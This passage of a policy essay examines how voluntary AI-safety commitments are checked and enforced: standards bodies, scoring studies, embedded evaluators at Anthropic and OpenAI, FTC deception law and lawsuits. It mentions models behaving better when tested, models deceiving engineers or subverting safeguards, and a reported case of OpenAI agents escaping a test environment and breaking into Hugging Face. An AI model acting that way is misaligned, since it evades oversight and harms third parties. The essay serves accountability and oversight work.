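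Insurance would be harder to copy. The nuclear insurer can charge more for a badly run plant because it has a fair idea of what a damaged reactor costs, but nobody can confidently estimate the cost of an AI-assisted pandemic. A mutual insurer for AI would have to start with smaller, more predictable losses, such as repairs after a test goes wrong.

### Proposals for a self-regulatory organisation

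Most current proposals for a stronger body borrow from American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees brokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and the law requires nearly all those that deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA is called a "self-regulatory" organisation, which is slightly misleading because its power comes from Congress.

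In July 2026, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body on this model in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers couldn't see in advance, and it could coordinate a slowdown.

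Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would have overseen it, and that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body. Any other agency would probably have needed a new law, though the SEC seems an odd choice to oversee a body that would test for pathogens.

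That version stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report in The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned to set up their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight.

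According to 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had helped to stall the order, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have made, which nobody has done for the 2023 list. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

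Without legal backing, this plan keeps FINRA's structure but loses most of its power over members. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, but a developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models. Stan notes that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers. They could create some by contract. For example, each member could deposit money that it would forfeit for breaking a rule, or large customers could agree to buy only from members in good standing, though competition lawyers would scrutinize the second idea.

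Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that such a body would have too much power over them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Hassabis's plan partly answers him by exempting models below the frontier and reserving board seats for open-source developers, though the board would still decide who is exempt because it would set the benchmarks.

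In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this risk by having more public governors than industry ones, though the paper warns that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but using only non-industry money for the work of defining "safe". That division seems right, because a company gains far more from a lenient definition than from cheap testing equipment.

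They also point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. For example, a single break-in could have exposed both companies' cryptography findings. Hassabis says little about this risk in his proposal. The body could guard against it by running the tests on each developer's premises and keeping only the results.

The new authority, which would certify auditors, may not open until 2027, but the Accord's signatories have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Three of the six signatories are not among the authority's founders. The first auditors will probably start work under standards they have negotiated with their clients, and the authority will then have to decide whether to certify them.

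## Checking whether companies did what they signed

The Accord is too new for anyone to have audited all six signatories, so most of the evidence on whether companies keep shared promises comes from older commitments. Researchers have scored companies' published documents, counted how many companies met a deadline and written to press offices. Since October 2026, some have also worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI is starting a similar programme.

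### Scoring what companies publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The indicators for red-teaming, for example, are whether a company tests with its own staff, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the listed risks.

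The researchers collected documents that each of the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance may have helped them, but the White House also wrote the list with large developers like them in mind.

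Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Sixteen companies with an average of 17% have 272 percentage points between them, so the five that scored anything averaged about 54%. This commitment had only three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, so Google and Amazon must have met one each. That makes 8 marks out of a possible 48. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but that can't be right, because even five companies with two marks each would bring the average only to 21%.)

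A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that a company protected its weights. The company may have protected them without saying so, since only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with mediocre security could therefore score two out of three by describing it well on its website, even though a company with excellent security that it never discusses would score zero.

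Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security could help thieves. They still count silence as failure because the companies made their promises in public, and because at least one company had met each of the three indicators without apparent harm. This is a good argument for disclosing whether an insider programme exists, but a weaker one for disclosing details of how it works.

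The scoring also treats companies inconsistently when a commitment doesn't really apply to them. Companies that make no images or sound got full marks for labelling AI-made content, which helped to raise the average on that commitment to 92%. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them. But companies with few weights of their own to protect got no such allowance. Palantir, which mostly builds on other developers' models, scored 100% on labelling and zero on protecting weights. Meta also scored zero on protecting weights, although it had little to protect from theft because it was then publishing the weights of its best models.

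The two scorers agreed on 76% of their first judgments. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring is decent but not precise. OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 80% differ by a single indicator, which means very little, but the gap between OpenAI and the five companies on 37% is much too large to be explained by disagreement between scorers.

Vague promises caused many of the disagreements. The researchers gave Meta the mark for "protecting children" because it works with two child protection groups, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another team could reasonably have withheld the mark.

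Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have signed a list of things it already did. To find out, researchers could score documents from before July 2023 against the same 30 indicators and see which answers changed. They could also score a few similar companies that never signed.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

A promise to publish something by a set date is much easier to check. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks these documents, listed twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories at the end of 2025.

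| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published between the summit and the end of February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Draft in February 2025, later version in August | xAI |
| Published; joined after the summit | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

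The count depends on what qualifies as a framework. IBM summarised how it already manages AI but included no policy on severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the total from twelve to fourteen. A strict judge could also call xAI late, because it had only a draft in February.

A missing framework at Inflection is probably not a great danger, because the company lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. The gaps at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral matter more because both still release capable models. In its July 2026 index, based on evidence gathered nearly sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral may have written one that outsiders can't see, since it signed the EU code, under which companies with the most capable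 models send their frameworks to the AI Office.

METR does not vouch for the content of the frameworks it lists, and it tracks only one of the Seoul promises, an easy one. Checking whether a company has kept its promise to stop at a threshold requires seeing its test results.

### Asking the companies

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the AI Elections Accord ten months earlier. It asked each for a statement on its progress, preferably going through the numbered commitments one by one, and gave them about four weeks. Companies that had also signed the White House commitments had to cover both lists. The Center already had some companies' answers to a similar request that Senator Mark Warner had sent in May 2024.

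The replies varied in speed and detail. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day with a link to an update on its election work. The chip designer Arm sent one paragraph, almost entirely about technical standards for tracing where content comes from. Google went through the White House list commitment by commitment but referred the Center to an existing web page for the elections accord. Amazon (2025) answered twelve days late, ignored the numbering and did not mention elections.

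Those omissions are the most informative part of the companies' answers. On security, Amazon described how it encrypts its customers' data, but the White House commitment is about protecting model weights. Google's answer covered its general security framework and a new industry coalition but left out insider threats, which the commitment names. Both answers are consistent with the low marks for weight security in the White House study. They don't prove that either company lacks protection, because a press officer may have written about whatever material was available.

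Wang and colleagues recount that in 2024 *MIT Technology Review* also asked the first seven White House signatories how they had carried out each promise, and that all except Inflection replied. The magazine found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing.

Companies can answer an open question such as "What progress have you made?" with a list of achievements. A narrower question would be harder to avoid. For the elections accord, the Center could have asked how many reports of fake candidate audio each company received in October 2024 and how many it dealt with within a day. A company that doesn't know these numbers probably isn't doing much about the problem, and if a company refuses to share them, its choice is at least visible.

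Companies can also report without being asked. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them. The page saves a checker weeks of searching, but a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as keeping a promise. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. The researchers disagreed, because anyone could already read that material.

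### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima code has no signatories, so strictly speaking no company can break it. The OECD instead publishes developers' answers to a voluntary questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. The questions cover the code's main subjects, such as assessing risk, security, incidents and labelling AI-made content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

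The format solves one of the problems the Brennan Center identified. Every organisation answers the same questions, so a reader can compare replies between organisations and from one year to the next. If a developer wrote in 2025 that outsiders test all its major models and later wrote that they test "selected" models, the change would be easy to spot.

The OECD does not audit the answers companies give on its reporting form, and a company that never fills it in has broken no promise. Organisations that are proud of their work are more likely to take part, so the published reports probably make the industry look better than it is. A convener could easily fix the participation problem by having signatories of the next shared commitment agree to complete the form each year, but someone would still have to check a sample of the answers.

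### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, gave each company a grade in each area and explained their reasons. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

Survey answers can provide evidence that a company hasn't put in one place. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, OpenAI listed the outside groups that had tested its o3 model and said these groups had received early versions as well as candidates for the final one.

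The table shows the overall grades and the grades for four of the six areas. "Existential safety" is about whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of very advanced AI.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | B- | D |
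| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the change may have been tiny. The institute's summary gives the best grade for existential safety as C-, but the highest in its scorecard is D+.

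These grades measure safety in general, not whether companies kept their promises. For example, the panel criticised Anthropic's military work, which none of the main shared commitments forbids, and graded DeepSeek, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out to businesses choosing a supplier that the grades also don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

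The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. All four companies had made a shared promise at Seoul to stop at thresholds they set themselves, so a company can loosen its framework and still comply with the wording of that promise, and a tracker would record only that the framework had a new version.

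The institute is a campaign group, and at least one panel member, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that advocates regulation. A company with a bad grade could fairly object that a different panel would have been more generous. It would have more trouble dismissing its ranking, because the same panel graded its rivals.

The index and the White House study rank the companies similarly. Both place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, though OpenAI leads the study and Anthropic leads the index. This agreement is some evidence that the rankings are accurate, but it is weaker than it seems because both favor companies that publish a lot.

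METR's tracker shows that xAI has published the framework called for in Seoul and Z.ai has not, yet Z.ai gets the higher overall grade in the index. The panel thought xAI's framework had little effect because nothing in the company's procedures connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. It gave Z.ai some credit for research and incident response, but thought the company's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Both results can be right, since xAI kept its promise to publish a framework, but the framework may not make its models much safer.

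### Evaluators inside the company

All the checks so far depend on what companies choose to reveal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly so they could verify whether the company was keeping its commitments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want to work inside an AI company. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and a model that works against its developer could already have done harm. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the finished model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the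 model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

METR has moved towards this role in stages. It once published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to explain that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of a risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

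Since October, six METR staff have worked at Anthropic using the company's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That power mattered from the first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

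Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. This is believable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. But METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Readers can't weigh that evidence themselves, but they learn what METR thinks and roughly how much was removed, which is far more than they would learn from a company's press release.

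Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it couldn't work because METR had too few staff, no power that Anthropic couldn't take away, and too little independence. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal tie to a client would normally have to step aside.

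The strongest objection is about the companies' power over the evaluators. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The evaluators' social ties to the companies are harder to judge. Few people know enough about frontier models to examine one, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Naming the evaluators and their connections would help readers more than a rule that excluded most of the qualified people.

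### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own, more limited programme on 16 November. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the four arrangements at OpenAI. The details come from the evaluators' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
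|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Publication | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
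| What the evaluator can disclose about removals | Whether they happened and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within the access it gets. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

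Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

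Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme keeps OpenAI's promise under the Accord, whose wording is loose enough to allow this. But the first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, while the Accord's controls also cover biological and chemical threats, so even four excellent reports could leave the controls against those threats unexamined.

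Two of the publication rules are likely to cause trouble. One bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one of them. If it found that an unreleased model regularly deceived the engineers using it, it would report this to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but it couldn't tell the public. Apollo's argument for working inside companies was that some of the worst risks arise before release, and this rule could leave findings about those risks unpublished.

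The other rule covers conversations with employees. If an engineer told Apollo Research that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from computer logs. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

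OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, which is one of the seven principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually allow such a delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when a company has broken a commitment. If a company skipped a test and ran it only after the assessor complained, the report should include the original failure as well as the later test.

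### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company relies on employees to explain what the records mean and where to look. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

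OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found that the three broke company policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

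The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Each account may be partly true, since an employee can break a legitimate rule about what staff send to outsiders while doing the work the company hired them for. Either way, an engineer who has just seen three people lose their jobs and isn't sure what staff are allowed to share will probably say less to an assessor than one who has clear instructions.

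Companies could reduce that uncertainty by giving employees a short written list of what they may not tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish them for discussing anything else. They would then have to keep that promise. The Future of Life Institute's panel found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

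### Matching the method to the promise

No single method of checking suits every commitment, so before the wording is final, drafters should decide how each one will be checked.

| Promise | Most suitable check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by a set date | A public tracker | Whether the framework is any good |
| Publish test results with each major release | Scoring the published documents | Tests the company ran and left out |
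| Act against deceptive election content | Specific questions about numbers, plus outside tests with harmless fakes | Content that nobody reports |
| Protect model weights | An evaluator inside the company | Details that are unsafe to publish |
| Stop if a risk passes a threshold | An evaluator inside the company who reports to people able to stop the work | Dangers for which the company sets no threshold |

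A promise to stop needs more than good access for evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this, while clean records would only make it more likely. A promise to stop could be turned into a similar claim, such as "No model has passed our threshold without the safeguards we promised." An evaluator could test this claim, and a board shown a counterexample couldn't easily dismiss it as a matter of opinion.

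Public methods probably can't reveal much more about how companies protect model weights. The White House study gave eleven companies a zero because it found no disclosures from them, and Amazon's and Google's replies to the Brennan Center didn't answer the question. An embedded evaluator could answer yes or no to each of the study's three questions: whether the company has security specific to model weights, whether it has an insider-threat programme, and whether it limits access to the weights. Publishing those answers for each signatory would reveal almost nothing useful to a thief, and it would show which of the eleven companies lacked these protections and which had only failed to disclose them.

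## What happens when a promise is broken

If an evaluator finds that a signatory never set up the insider-threat programme it promised, critics can embarrass the company and officials can press it to comply. A consumer agency or a private group may be able to take it to court, and public authorities in Europe and California may be able to fine it. Most shared commitments rely on embarrassment and official pressure, which a determined company can usually withstand.

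### Publicity

Google gave the public access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. In the 2023 White House commitments, it had promised to publish a report on each significant new model it released, and the Seoul commitments repeat that promise. Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a model card, a short summary of what a model can do and how the developer tested it. A fuller report followed at the end of April.

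Sixty British parliamentarians sent an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 29 August, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and the former defence secretary Des Browne signed it. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model. Google told Time magazine that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outsiders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

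Google had labelled the March version "experimental". The parliamentarians interpreted "release" more plausibly, since anyone could use the model, but neither text sets a date for the report. Without a deadline, a company can always claim to be working on it. Google would have found the letter much harder to answer if the promise had included the words "on the day of release".

The letter came four months after Google published the missing report, so it could only affect later releases. Google published a model card when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The criticism may have helped, but Google might have improved its procedures anyway.

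Publicity works best when the breach is easy to explain, such as failing to publish a promised document. Running biology tests badly may be a worse breach, but few newspapers would cover it. Publicity also has less effect if every leading developer breaks the same promise, because customers can't switch to one that kept it.

### The task force and its dates

The White House can put more pressure on the Accord's signatories than a newspaper can. Five days after the signing, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

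An Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications prompted the task force's first action, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning doesn't specify what would happen to a company that ignored it.

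The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day window, ending on about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Stan adds that Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other problems.

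On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on five dated promises. The table lists each promise and the least a company could do and still plausibly claim to have kept it.

| Date | Promise | The least that might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give existing staff a new title |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract |
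| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write undemanding standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance | Try to arrange the meeting |

Some press reports make the dates sound compulsory. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls them "firm deadlines" that the companies "must" meet, although it also describes the Accord as non-binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's more careful wording, "official deadlines" under a "nonbinding accord".

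In the passages of the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes, the companies "committed to" having the minimum standards and "will aim to" hold the board meeting. Officials cited no law or contract that would oblige the companies to do either, and they stated no penalty. The dated commitments are therefore voluntary, though they are easier to check than the undated ones in the Accord.

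Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now deal with the six signatories through the Frontier Model Forum instead of contacting each separately. That could be awkward for Nvidia and xAI, which were not members in June. The timing is also awkward because the task force's 120 days end less than two weeks after the January dates, probably before most auditors have reported. Unless Clayton's working group continues, it's unclear which officials would follow up with a company whose audit never finished.

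### When a broken promise is deception

In the United States, a company that breaks a public promise may also break the law on deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things to prove deception:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
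2. Consumers who were behaving reasonably would have understood it in the misleading way.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

The FTC would have a strong case if a developer's website stated that an independent auditor checks the safety controls on every model it sells, but the company had never hired one. The statement is false, a reasonable reader would believe it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A company that promised to hire an auditor by a certain date, tried to find one and missed the date would be much harder to pursue. A promise about the future is deceptive mainly if the company never intended to keep it, or kept advertising it after giving up. The case would be weaker still if the company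 had said only that it "will aim to" hire an auditor.

The two sides would probably also argue about materiality. A business that buys an AI agent to manage its servers may well care whether the agent breaks into other people's computers, but someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday poems may not care who audits its biosecurity controls. A pledge signed at the White House also isn't obviously addressed to either customer. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company repeated the pledge in its marketing.

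The FTC has previously treated membership of a voluntary industry code as a claim to consumers. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking cookies it had placed on the computers of Apple Safari users. Google had told users that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. The FTC alleged that Google had not met this requirement. Google settled without admitting liability.

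The FTC could seek a fine in that case because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it usually obtains an order forbidding further misrepresentation, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2011, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Eight years is a long time in AI, so an order would do more to deter a second broken promise than to remedy the first.

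The FTC does not appear to have brought a deception case against a frontier developer for breaking a shared safety commitment. Its AI cases have mostly been about products that didn't work as advertised. DoNotPay, for example, agreed to pay $193,000 over claims about its "robot lawyer".

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an ABC News report that the investigation covers allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, but the FTC has not publicly identified the conduct it is examining. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the agency issued subpoenas to both companies in October. The investigation began in the summer, before the Accord was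 signed, so it was not opened to enforce the Accord.

The FTC also planned to request information from METR, the nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic. If an evaluator's records can become evidence in a deception case, company lawyers have a reason to restrict what the evaluator sees. A convener could limit this problem by having companies promise evaluators a fixed minimum of access, so that giving them less would be a visible breach.

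Ferguson now runs the agency investigating the companies and helps to lead the task force that agrees on dates with them. This may give his requests more weight, but it may also make him reluctant to sue over an agreement that the president presents as a success. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC.

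### Private lawsuits

Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act, but some state laws let them bring similar claims. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. In 2004 voters narrowed the state's Unfair Competition Law to require private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which few members of the public could do if a developer skipped a safety test.

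Lawyers are testing that limit in a case over OpenAI's agents. In July 2026 the agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and a law firm sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the complaint at length, LASST is suing over its own injury and wants court orders and legal fees, not damages. Duball therefore appears to be mistaken in calling the case a class action.

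LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. A second California law, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. To show an injury, LASST points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had diverted staff time to oppose an insurer's policy.

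LASST may have more trouble with the word "knowingly". OpenAI could argue that nobody there knew the agents would attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI shut down a compromised tool on 5 July, after agents had used it to reach the internet, and resumed the tests two days later. The break-in began on 10 July. That account, if a court accepts it, would at least suggest that OpenAI knew of the general danger.

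OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No court appears to have ruled on it by early December.

OpenAI signed the Accord more than two months after the break-in, so the suit isn't about a broken promise. But LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If the court grants it, OpenAI will have a legal duty similar to the Accord's clause on unintended access, and could face penalties for contempt if it breaches that duty. In a separate suit, Florida's attorney general has asked for a broader order, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

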